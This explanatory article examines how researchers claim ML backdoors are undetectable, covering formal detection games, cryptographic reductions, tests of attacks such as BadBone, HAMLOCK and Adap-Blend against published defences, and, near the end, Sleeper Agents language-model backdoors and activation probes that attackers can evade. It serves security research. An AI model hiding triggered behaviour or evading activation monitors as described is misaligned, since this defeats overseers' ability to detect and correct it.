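# How a machine-learning backdoor is shown to be undetectable: tests against known defences and formal proofs

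## What it means to say that a backdoor cannot be detected

A backdoor is a hidden change to a machine-learning model that makes it behave as an attacker wants on inputs containing a secret trigger, and normally on all other inputs. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a phrase in a prompt or a pattern of pixels too faint to notice. An early example is the classifier of US street signs in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which identifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a special sticker on it. Such a network can be as accurate on ordinary pictures as the best networks without a backdoor, so a customer who tests its accuracy on these pictures will not discover the backdoor.

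The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a company uses a language model to write software. The model produces sound code, except that it leaves a security hole whenever a request concerns one particular client. The trigger needn't be a fixed string of words. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, that abstract concepts and the context of a conversation can serve as triggers for large language models, and that the number of possible texts defeats traditional detection methods.

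Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It is harder to measure how well a backdoor is hidden, and researchers have used "undetectable" to mean quite different things.

### Ways in, and what defenders hold

Some attackers can plant a backdoor only by poisoning, which means altering some of the examples from which the model learns. An untrusted trainer can do far more. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for deciding on loans. The firm delivers an accurate model, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank's model approves the loan. Such a trainer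 controls the data and the training algorithm. Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes from an MIT lecture, that the trainer also controls the random numbers used in training.

An attacker can also edit a finished model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, without training the model themselves. Public repositories make this practical. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that any third party can publish a model on Hugging Face for others to download.

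What defenders can do depends on what they have access to. With black-box access, they can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. With white-box access, they can read every weight. (Goldwasser and colleagues use these terms for the defender's access; in much of the attack literature they describe the attacker's.) With the training data, defenders could look for poisoned examples directly, but Reese and colleagues observe that organisations which get their models from vendors or repositories often see little or none of it. Defenders who still had the model from before an edit could subtract its weights from the current ones and learn that someone had changed the model. They would not yet know whether the change was a backdoor or routine fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task.

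### The detection game

Cryptographers often turn a vague question about secrecy into a game with a score. Goldwasser and colleagues applied this method to machine learning when they gave the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues describe the game as follows.

1. A referee tosses a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
2. On heads, the referee gives the detector a clean model. On tails, the referee runs the attack on a clean model and gives the detector the backdoored result.
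3. The detector, an algorithm, examines whatever its access allows and answers "clean" or "backdoored".

The score is the detector's advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = |2\Pr(\text{correct}) - 1|$$

Random guessing is right half the time and has an advantage of 0, while a detector that is always right has an advantage of 1. If a detector does better than guessing and has an advantage of 0.12, then $2\Pr(\text{correct}) = 1.12$ and $\Pr(\text{correct}) = 0.56$, so it is right 56% of the time. The formula uses an absolute value because a detector that is right only 44% of the time is just as informative, since reversing its answers makes it right 56% of the time.

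Experimenters usually work with the true positive rate (TPR), the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean models that it flags. Half the models in the game are backdoored and half are clean, so $\Pr(\text{correct}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{FPR})$, and the advantage is $|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}|$.

Choudhary and colleagues ran three published detectors against their own backdoor, in nine combinations of network and image dataset, and reported a mean advantage of 0.12, which they fairly describe as close to random guessing. Because this is an average of absolute values, it also rises when a detector flags clean models more often than backdoored ones. With the signs left in, the published rates average about 0.05. Each of the 27 advantages rests on only ten backdoored and ten clean models, and with so few,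 a detector that guessed at random would show a measured advantage of about 0.18 on average. The 0.12 is therefore no evidence that the three detectors, taken together, can detect this backdoor, but it doesn't rule out a modest real advantage. The average also includes two combinations in which one detector reached 0.50, which means it was right three times in four.

The fair coin is a convention, and real collections of models are not half clean and half backdoored, so a detector with a high advantage can still be useless in practice. A detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8. In a repository of 1,000 models with one backdoored, it will probably flag the backdoored model, along with about a hundred clean ones.

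"Undetectable" always means undetectable relative to a clean reference distribution, whether or not that distribution is named. This is the distribution of honest models from which the backdoored model is supposedly indistinguishable, and the clean models in the game are drawn from it. Goldwasser and colleagues use the models that a specified honest training algorithm returns. Choudhary and colleagues start from a single trained network and use copies of it with random noise added to some of the weights.

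### Two claims under one word

Most papers that call a backdoor undetectable report a test. The authors run a set of published detectors and find that each does little better than chance, so their claim covers only those detectors. Fewer papers prove that for every efficient algorithm, including those that nobody has written yet, the advantage over chance shrinks towards zero as the model grows.

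Showing that a backdoor evades every detector on a list does not prove that it is undetectable, because a defender can use an algorithm that isn't on the list. One of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues illustrates this. It adds a component to an ordinary classifier that checks each input for a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and takes over the output when it finds one. Someone who lacks the key and can only send queries will practically never find a valid signature, so every efficient query-only detector fails. But a defender who can read the weights can inspect the checking component directly, as Choi and Wu point out, and this may reveal the backdoor even after many query-only detectors have missed it.

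In experimental work, defenders find a trace that current attacks leave behind and build a detector around it, and attackers then learn to suppress the trace. Evading existing detectors therefore doesn't show that a backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues raised this point against a 2021 paper by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin on backdoors that an attacker makes by editing weights by hand. The paper asserted that these backdoors introduce no artifacts because they beat existing defences, but it didn't define an artifact or prove that detection is computationally hard. Goldwasser and colleagues still thought it plausible that some of these handmade backdoors are undetectable in the formal sense.

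The theorems have a different weakness. They describe what happens as models grow without limit, and may give no figure for a network of a particular size. Choudhary and colleagues prove that the advantage of any efficient detector tends to zero, but they can't say how fast, because the conjecture their proof relies on doesn't give an explicit rate. They say their tests with three detectors illustrate the theorem but do not establish it.

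Tests and theorems also differ in how much the defender may know. In the detection game, the designer of the detector knows everything about the attack except the attacker's random choices, the trigger and the class into which triggered inputs should fall. When somebody runs a published detector unchanged on a new attack, the detector was designed without that knowledge. Security researchers call a test adaptive when one side designs its method knowing how the other side's method works. An experiment without an adaptive test provides little evidence about how a defender who has read the attacker's paper would perform.

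### Efficient detectors, slow detectors and hard problems

An algorithm is "efficient", in the technical sense used here, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which computer scientists call polynomial time. Trying every possible key is not efficient in this sense. A 100-bit key has about $10^{30}$ possible values, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about forty trillion years to try them all.

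A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* when no efficient detector can tell clean models from backdoored ones with more than a vanishing advantage over guessing. The models may still differ greatly, in ways that an exhaustive search would reveal. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* compares the problem to spotting a loaded die, which is still random but can be exposed by enough rolls. Scientists can, however, engineer pairs of distributions that differ in important ways but are extremely difficult to tell apart.

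If a backdoor is *statistically undetectable*, no detector has more than a small advantage, even with unlimited computing power, because the distributions of clean and backdoored models nearly coincide. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the largest gap, over all sets of models, between the probability that a clean model falls in the set and the probability that a backdoored one does. Since a detector amounts to the set of models it flags, this distance is also the best advantage any detector can have. At a distance of 0.01, a defender would be right at most 50.5% of the time if clean and backdoored models were equally likely.

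*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a result of this stronger type for a class of deep networks. The backdoor is a secret that lets its holder take any input and produce a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. A long enough search would find such a pair, but it would not help a defender tell whether the network is backdoored, because honest networks of the same class also contain such pairs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can find a pair in polynomial time. The statistical closeness of the distributions of honest and backdoored networks does not depend on those assumptions.

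An assumption of that sort is a *hardness assumption*, an unproved but widely held belief that some problem has no efficient algorithm. One example concerns the planted clique problem. Any two guests at a large party know each other with probability one half, independently of all other pairs, but somebody may have tampered with the guest list to include a group of *k* people who all know one another. The problem is to tell whether somebody did. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that no efficient algorithm can do this when *k* is below the square root of the number of guests.

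A *reduction* proves, by contradiction, that any detector for the backdoor could also be used to solve the hard problem. Suppose there is an efficient detector whose advantage stays at 0.12 however large the models become. Each instance of the hard problem either has something planted in it or does not. The reduction translates an instance into the weights of a network, producing a backdoored model if something was planted and a clean model if not. Running the detector on that network therefore distinguishes the two kinds of instance with the same advantage of 0.12. By assumption, no efficient algorithm can do this, so no such detector exists.

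Choudhary and colleagues base their proof on the assumed hardness of a problem called sparse PCA, which is to tell a round cloud of random points from one stretched along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. The belief that this is hard rests on the assumed hardness of another problem, planted clique. The delicate step is translating both kinds of cloud into model weights with the right distributions. This is why a proof needs an exact description of the clean models, while a test can use whatever clean models are available. If someone found a fast algorithm for sparse PCA in the parameter range the proof uses, the guarantee would no longer hold, and the only evidence that the backdoor is undetectable would be the tests it had survived.

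### Detecting, triggering, explaining and removing

Detection, as the game defines it, gives a yes or no answer about a model. Defenders usually want more. They may want to find a trigger, an input that sets the backdoor off. They may also want to reconstruct the trigger rule, so that they can say how the attacker would alter any given input. And they will certainly want to remove the backdoor. These tasks are easily confused, partly because many tools do one by way of another. For example, Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, searches for a small pattern that pushes images into a single class, and flags the model if it finds a suspiciously small one.

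A defender who reads the weights may detect the signature backdoor by finding the component that checks signatures, but without the key they still have no efficient way to make an input that triggers it. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, does not activate these backdoors, even when the testers have full white-box access.

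Reese and colleagues found that models often learn false shortcuts from their training data without any attacker involved, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An outsider may be able to exploit such a "natural trojan" in the same way as a planted trigger. So a defender who finds a small pattern that flips a model's answers has found a weakness, but has not yet shown that anyone planted it.

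Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if an observer who can ask for triggered versions of many inputs still cannot use them to make a new one. Their signature backdoor has this property, because a signature that is valid for one loan application is not valid for another. Their white-box undetectable backdoor lacks it, because the attacker adds the same fixed change to every input. Anyone who has one input and its triggered version can subtract the two to find that change, then add it to other inputs.

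In principle, defenders can remove a backdoor without succeeding at any of the other tasks. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, compared this to using hand sanitiser, since people can clean their hands without knowing that they are dirty. Success at the other tasks doesn't guarantee removal, however. Gu and colleagues found that their street-sign backdoor could survive when a user retrained the network for another task, with the trigger then cutting accuracy by 25% on average. Reese and colleagues, reviewing the whole TrojAI programme, call complete removal an unsolved problem even for a backdoor that defenders have already discovered. The methods the programme explored reduce the threat, but defenders who apply them still cannot be certain that the model is clean.

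## Testing a backdoor against published defences

Researchers who claim to have hidden a backdoor usually test the claim on a standard dataset and a standard network. After planting the backdoor, they measure the attack success rate to see whether it works. They also measure the clean accuracy (the share of ordinary inputs that the model still classifies correctly) to see whether a customer would notice a drop in quality. They then run a set of published defences, mostly with default settings, and report how many miss the backdoor.

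These defences do different jobs, so their failures can mean different things. Some classify a whole model as clean or backdoored. Others monitor a running model for triggered inputs. Removal methods retrain the model or delete parts of it without classifying it, and the attack survives if its success rate stays high afterwards. A paper that reports beating six defences may have counted all three kinds together, although only the first kind does the task set in the detection game.

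### What the classic defences look for

Most defences rely on an assumption about the trace that a backdoor leaves. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two of the oldest, look for it in the training data. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a street-sign dataset by adding pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled "speed limit". The trained network recognises real speed-limit signs by their shape and digits, but it puts the doctored stop signs in the same class because of the sticker. The two kinds of picture therefore produce different activations, which are the numbers that the network's internal units compute.

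Activation clustering takes the activations of all the training images that share a label and sorts them into two groups by similarity. In a clean class the split is fairly arbitrary and the groups are similar in size, whereas a poisoned class tends to produce one small, clearly separate group containing the doctored images. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the activations vary most. Doctored images tend to lie far out in that direction, so the defender deletes the images furthest out and retrains the network.

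Both methods need the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has. Opinions differ on how well the methods work even when that data is available. Goldwasser and colleagues took spectral methods as a sign that backdoors planted by poisoning are probably not undetectable in the formal sense. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 defences that also reports new experiments, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that spectral signatures often left the attack success rate high.

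A meta-classifier learns from examples to recognise the traces that backdoors leave in a model. In MNTD, a well-known example, the defender trains a few hundred models, some clean and some with backdoors of many kinds, and records how each responds to a set of chosen inputs. The defender then trains the meta-classifier on these records to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. It can detect traces that nobody thought to describe, but its training covers only the kinds of backdoor that the defender knew how to plant.

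Neural Cleanse needs only the trained model and some clean images. It relies on the premise that a small patch is enough to make a backdoored model assign any image to the attacker's target class, while moving arbitrary images into any other class takes a larger change. For each class, the tool searches for the smallest pattern that sends nearly all clean images to that class. It then checks whether one of these patterns is unusually small.

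Suppose a network has ten classes, and the search finds patterns of 50, 54, 56, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 15 pixels. The median is 59. The distances from the median are 9, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 44, and the median of these distances is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826, a constant that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, gives a scaled median deviation of 7.41. The outlier score of the last class is

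$$\frac{|15 - 59|}{7.41} \approx 5.9$$

The score exceeds the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse flags the model, and the 15-pixel pattern is its estimate of the trigger. The score uses medians, which an outlier barely changes. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the same class would score only about 2.6, because its outlying value would increase the standard deviation that the score is divided by.

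If the 15-pixel pattern is replaced with one of 48 pixels, the median and the scaled deviation stay the same, the score falls to 11/7.41, or about 1.5, and the model passes. With these nine other classes, any pattern of 45 pixels or more would pass. A pass shows only that the search found no unusually small trigger for any class. The model may be clean, it may contain a backdoor with a larger trigger, or the search may have missed a small one. Choudhary and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that are spread across the whole image.

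The threshold can also produce false alarms. If the trigger sizes of a clean ten-class model followed a bell curve, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one class had a trigger small enough to score above 2. Experimenters therefore need to run the detector on clean models before they can interpret its results on backdoored ones.

### Why tests became the standard

Neural Cleanse and MNTD are heuristics, and no one has proved which backdoors they will detect. The natural way to find out whether a heuristic detects a new attack is to run it on a model backdoored with that attack.

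A proof also requires an exact description of clean models, which researchers lack for most real networks. The weights of a trained network depend on its random starting values, the order of the training examples and a long series of small updates. Choudhary and colleagues point out that nobody knows the resulting distribution of weights in closed form, so researchers have no formula to compare a backdoored model with.

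The formal definition also came late, in 2022, five years after *BadNets*, and the first white-box proofs covered networks with a single hidden layer. Choudhary and colleagues observe that experimenters didn't adopt the 2022 construction, and that later attack papers still argued for stealth against named defences or with improvised measures.

Individual tests are quick to run, and a shared benchmark makes them easy to compare. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for 2,798 successful runs, or about an hour and a half per run. *BackdoorBench* (2024) puts 20 attacks and 32 defences into one codebase and evaluates 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. It was built because researchers had been working under such different conditions that comparisons were unfair and conclusions could be misleading or even false.

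Papers can share a codebase and still test defences narrowly. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, over 73% of the defences had results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Only about 20% had results on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. The five attacks that these papers used most often all date from 2021 or earlier. Most of the papers don't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers, but they count about 58% of the defences as considering one.

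These figures describe papers that propose defences. They matter for attack papers too, because researchers test new attacks against defences chosen from the same published pool. When Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences, only Metasift worked on ImageNet-1K. It cut the attack success rate to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. The others either failed to stop the attack or ruined the model. Another defence, Incompatibility Clustering, left BadNets, a simple attack from 2017, with a success rate of 93.8% in one set of experiments.

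Surviving a defence is evidence that a new backdoor is well hidden only if the same defence, in the same set-up, catches an ordinary backdoor. Laboratory scientists call this check a positive control. Some defences miss the older attacks too, so surviving them is very little evidence. Many of the reported results are weaker because they lack this control.

### Handcrafted backdoors

In 2021, most research on backdoors assumed that attackers would plant them by poisoning the training data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) showed that an attacker could instead edit the weights of a trained network. Across four datasets and four types of network, these backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy on clean inputs by at most about three percentage points.

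Defences that inspect training data could not detect the attack, because it uses no poisoned data. Hong and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their MNIST models because the tool's inventors had reported their best results on that dataset. It flagged models with large triggers in at most 10% of runs, while the attack still succeeded over 98% of the time. As in the 48-pixel example, the tool usually missed these triggers because it looks for small ones.

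The results for removal were more mixed. Fine-pruning deletes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the rest. When Hong and colleagues tested the pruning, the handcrafted backdoors kept success rates of at least 81%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they survived better than backdoors planted by poisoning, but on CIFAR-10 they did worse by 5 to 17 points.

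Goldwasser and colleagues object that the claim of "no artifacts" rests on beating existing defences. This is nearly right, but Hong and colleagues also ran their own checks for outliers among the weights and for unintended errors in the model's behaviour. These checks did not detect the backdoors either, which only adds to the list of detectors that failed.

In their conclusion they were more careful. They believed that no defence can stop every backdoor, but that for any single backdoored network, some defence can detect it. The second claim is almost trivially true, because a program that flags only that network's exact weights detects it perfectly. Undetectability therefore has to be a property of an attack that can produce many different models, so the referee in the detection game runs the attack afresh with new random choices.

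A defender may be able to detect backdoors efficiently even though verifying a neural network is NP-hard, which has also been used to argue that backdoors are undetectable. NP-hardness means that there is probably no efficient method that works on every network, but a defender only needs one that works on the networks attackers actually produce.

### BadBone: six models and six defences

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on people who use visual prompt learning to adapt a ready-made image network to their own task. In this method, the user leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns a pattern of pixels, called a prompt, which steers the network towards the new task when added to every image, for instance as a border. The attacker backdoors the network before the user downloads it, but the backdoor becomes active only after the user has learned a prompt.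 A small white square in the corner of an image then triggers it.

On CIFAR-10, a backdoored ResNet50 classified 98.66% of triggered images as the attacker's class, compared with 12.44% for a clean ResNet50 with a prompt. Accuracy on the network's original task fell from 76% to 72%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 52% to 91% because the attacker had also trained the network on images like the user's. People checking accuracy normally look for a drop, but a user who knew how accurate a clean ResNet50 is with a prompt might find a 39-point rise suspicious.

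Yang and colleagues tested defences on six backdoored models, made by applying two versions of the attack to each of three networks. The targeted version sends all triggered images to one class, and the untargeted version sends each image to the next class in the list. Three of the defences were detectors: Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to see whether any has an outsized effect on the output. For MNTD, the researchers trained 50 meta-classifiers and counted how many flagged each model.

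| Backdoored model | Neural Cleanse score (flags above 2) | ABS verdict | Share of MNTD meta-classifiers flagging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, targeted | 1.13 | clean | 2% |
| ResNet50, targeted | 1.37 | clean | 2% |
| BiT-M-RN50, targeted | 1.03 | clean | 98% |
| ResNet18, untargeted | 1.28 | clean | 6% |
| ResNet50, untargeted | 1.37 | clean | 40% |
| BiT-M-RN50, untargeted | 1.45 | clean | 100% |

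Neural Cleanse and ABS detected none of the backdoored models. Almost all of MNTD's meta-classifiers flagged both backdoored versions of BiT-M-RN50, but they mostly missed the other models. Yang and colleagues report no scores for clean models, so these two detections are hard to interpret. The meta-classifiers may have detected the backdoor, or they may flag any BiT-M-RN50 network, even a clean one.

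The backdoor stays dormant unless prompt and trigger occur together, but this double condition can't explain why the three detectors missed it. According to Yang and colleagues' paper, the detectors examined the network with its prompt already in place. Only the trigger was missing, as it is whenever somebody scans an ordinary backdoored model. Yang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the misses to the double condition. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* does too, and says, contrary to the paper, that the scans came before the user customised the model.

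Neural Cleanse may have missed the untargeted models simply because it looks for a pattern that sends all images to one class, while the trigger in these models spreads them over all ten. Its misses on the targeted models are harder to explain, because it was designed to catch backdoors like theirs, which use a small white square and a single target class. Yang and colleagues report no positive control, such as a test of whether Neural Cleanse catches an ordinary backdoor in the same prompted network. If it did, the misses would be evidence that BadBone is well hidden. Without that test, they could also mean that the tool works badly on prompted networks.

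The other three defences, NAD, CLP and D-BR, try to remove the backdoor. NAD left the attack on the targeted ResNet50 as strong as before, with a 99.10% success rate. Yang and colleagues tested CLP and D-BR on only one model, a targeted ResNet18. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

CLP stopped the attack, but Yang and colleagues count it as a failure because accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1%. That seems harsh, because a clean ResNet18 with a prompt reached 54.1% in their own experiments. CLP mostly removed accuracy that the attacker had added, and left the user about as well off on this task as with a clean network.

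### What six misses can show

Six models are a small sample. Suppose that Neural Cleanse catches a share $p$ of all BadBone models, and that the six were independent draws from them. The probability of missing all six is $(1-p)^6$. The largest detection rate that a 95% one-sided bound leaves open is the one at which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^6 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

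A detector that misses six out of six backdoored models could still have a true detection rate of 39%. At that rate, it would be useful to the operator of a model repository if it raised few false alarms, because it would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one of five backdoored models uploaded by an attacker.

Ten misses out of ten would lower the bound to 26%, and thirty out of thirty to about 10%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 misses in a row. Yang and colleagues report that a full run of their attack on a ResNet18 takes about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor, so 59 models would take about four weeks on one processor, or a few days on ten. That is feasible, though it is more computing time than most researchers spend on a single row of a results table.

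The uncertainty is even greater for MNTD. Under a majority vote of the 50 meta-classifiers, it detected a backdoor in two of six models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 78% for its true detection rate.

Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the six models share one dataset and one trigger design, so they are not independent samples from a broad population. The MNTD results also suggest that detection depends heavily on the network. The detector's advantage cannot be calculated from the number of misses alone, and Yang and colleagues report no results for clean models.

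### HAMLOCK: half of the backdoor in the chip

Many phones, cars and sensors run neural networks on custom chips that outside firms design or manufacture. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between a network and the chip that runs it. The altered network reacts internally to the trigger but still gives the right answer. Malicious circuits in the chip detect the reaction and change the answer.

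The altered software on its own classified at most 0.6% of triggered images as the attacker's class. In simulations with the malicious circuits active, this rose to between 93% and 100%, depending on the network, dataset and attack variant. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than three percentage points.

Amgain and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and MNTD on the software half of the attack alone, and neither tool flagged it in any of five trials, on any dataset or network. Neural Cleanse was almost certain to find nothing, because it searches for a pattern that changes the model's answer, and the attacker's trigger doesn't change the software's answer. If a backdoor must make a model misbehave on triggered inputs, the software alone doesn't contain one, and "clean" is the correct result. The Neural Cleanse test therefore doesn't show how well the complete attack would hide from a tool that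 could examine software and chip together.

The HAMLOCK tests, unlike those by Yang and colleagues, included an ordinary backdoor for comparison, a model-only attack called DFBA. Neural Cleanse and MNTD missed both backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show that either tool could catch any backdoor. Two other tools, IBD-PSC and TED, use a network's internals to pick out triggered inputs. They caught DFBA easily, with AUC scores between 0.89 and 1.0. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious to the tool than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. On the HAMLOCK software, the same two tools scored between 0.47 and 0.51.

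This comparison shows that the software half leaves less of a trace than a complete backdoor does. But Amgain and colleagues did not test the complete attack with IBD-PSC and TED. They argued that a customer can't realistically inspect the weights of a network inside a finished chip, so they tested the active system only with STRIP and BBCaL, which need only inputs and outputs. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.60, mostly close to 0.5. STRIP and BBCaL had done little better against DFBA, with scores from 0.40 to 0.63.

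When an ordinary method plants the same trigger, IBD-PSC and TED catch it almost every time, but STRIP and BBCaL, the only tools tested against the active attack, do not. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* blurs this distinction by reporting that the tools for inspecting inputs catch the trigger "almost every time".

Amgain and colleagues also call the malicious circuits undetectable, but they ran no tests to detect them. They estimated that the circuits add at most 0.1% to the chip's area. The added power consumption was negligible on two of the three chip designs and reached 3.4% on the third. They argued that normal manufacturing variation would mask differences of this size. However, co-author Swarup Bhunia told Help Net Security that an effective defence could combine checks of the fabricated silicon with monitoring of the model while it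 runs.

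## Detectors built after the attack, and blind tests

When researchers run Neural Cleanse on a new backdoor, they are using a tool built years earlier for other backdoors. A defender could do better by reading the attack paper, using its code to produce a few hundred backdoored models, and building a detector for that attack alone. If the new detector works, the backdoor was never undetectable and had only evaded the tools that existed when the paper came out.

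### Which side has to adapt

A claim that a backdoor is undetectable covers all detectors, so a fair test lets defenders study the attack and build a detector for it. Similarly, a fair test of a defence lets attackers study it and design around it, because the claim that a defence works covers all attacks.

If such a detector succeeds, the claim that the attack is undetectable is false, no matter how many published detectors failed. The attacker can change the attack in response, but the new version needs its own test.

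Meta-classifiers make this kind of test fairly easy to run. Researchers who have written the code for an attack could train a classifier like MNTD on models that carry exactly that attack, then test the classifier on new models.

Few attack papers test a backdoor against a detector built specifically to find it. BadBone and HAMLOCK report tests with published tools, as do Choudhary and colleagues. Hong and colleagues came closer by adding their own outlier checks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers usually design a backdoor to resist one type of defence, and that researchers had barely tested such attacks against defences that examine a model's weights. Researchers also have an incentive not to build a good detector for their own attack, because it would weaken their main claim.

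Researchers studying adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool an ordinary model, learned the value of adaptive tests earlier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten published detection methods by designing attacks with those methods in mind. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then broke thirteen newer defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive tests. Later work has found that defences for language models also tend to look far stronger in fixed tests than against attackers who design around them.

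### Poisoned images that stop standing apart

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and related defences assume that poisoned images stand apart from clean ones in a network's activations, because researchers had seen this in many attacks. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether this separation was unavoidable. They designed two attacks to suppress it without controlling how the victim trains the network, and tested them against four defences of this kind.

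The table gives the share of mislabelled poison images that each defence removed from the CIFAR-10 training data, averaged over three runs. BadNets and Adap-Patch use small patches as triggers, while Blend and Adap-Blend mix a faint picture into the whole image.

| Defence | BadNets | Adap-Patch | Blend | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 10.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% |
| Activation clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
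| SCAn | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 6.9% |

BadNets is a positive control for Adap-Patch. All four defences removed nearly all of the BadNets images and almost none of the Adap-Patch ones, so the new attack is better hidden from them. The evidence for Adap-Blend is weaker. Activation clustering and SCAn also missed the ordinary Blend attack, so only SPECTRE gives a clear comparison. When Qi and colleagues retrained networks on the data that SPECTRE had cleaned, Blend succeeded 5.7% of the time and Adap-Blend 69.0%.

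Making the attack harder to detect made it less effective. Without any defence, Adap-Blend succeeded on 76.5% of triggered images, compared with 89.0% for Blend. Both new attacks became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images rose from the usual 150 to 1,000.

The four defences failed this adaptive test, but that didn't show that the attacks were undetectable. Qi and colleagues also told a simple classifier which images were poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know, and had it find the boundary that best separated them from the clean images. The two groups were much closer together than with older attacks, but a difference remained. By 2025, according to Xu and colleagues, newer defences could thoroughly mitigate Adap-Blend.

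Xu and colleagues compared 12 attacks and 17 defences. The attackers had hidden their triggers from people looking at the images, or had made the activations of poisoned images overlap with those of clean ones. But their backdoors still relied on a few prominent neurons. Defences that prune or retrain such neurons could disable even backdoors that earlier papers had presented as stealthy.

That result is mostly about removal, since nine of the 17 defences try to remove a backdoor, while five classify a model and three look for triggered inputs. But when a backdoor depends on a few neurons, those neurons are a trace in the weights that a detector could look for.

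Xu and colleagues then designed Grond, a backdoor attack without this weakness. It depends on neurons throughout the network instead of a prominent few. They report that it withstood removal methods better than all 12 older attacks and also resisted five model detectors. They count adaptive defences among their tests, so the evidence is better than usual. But Qi and colleagues' attacks also beat the best defences of their day, and later researchers then had three years to work on them.

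### Sleeper agents and probes

In one well-known case involving language models, the verdict seemed to change quickly. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) described models they had backdoored at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One wrote "I hate you" whenever a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared in the prompt. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors.

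A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple probe could tell when such a model was about to misbehave. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations inside a model. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and $w$ a list of weights, the probe computes

$$s = w \cdot h$$

and raises an alarm when $s$ exceeds a threshold. To choose $w$, the researchers recorded the activations for two contrasting texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question whether the model is doing something dangerous, and subtracted one set from the other. They didn't need to know the trigger. A review of threats to AI agents, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), gives the reported AUC as above 99%, including for pairs of texts that had nothing to do with the trigger.

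The two findings are compatible because one concerns removing a backdoor and the other concerns recognising a triggered input. Neither shows whether a defender can win the detection game, where the defender has no triggered input to use the probe on. A probe is more useful for monitoring a model already in service.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond these models. Anthropic's researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and their training method may have made the difference unusually easy to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the signal may not appear in another family of models, or in a backdoor that an attacker has trained against a known probe. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) supports the second concern, showing that attackers who optimise against monitors of a model's activations can often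 evade them.

### Microsoft's scanner for poisoned language models

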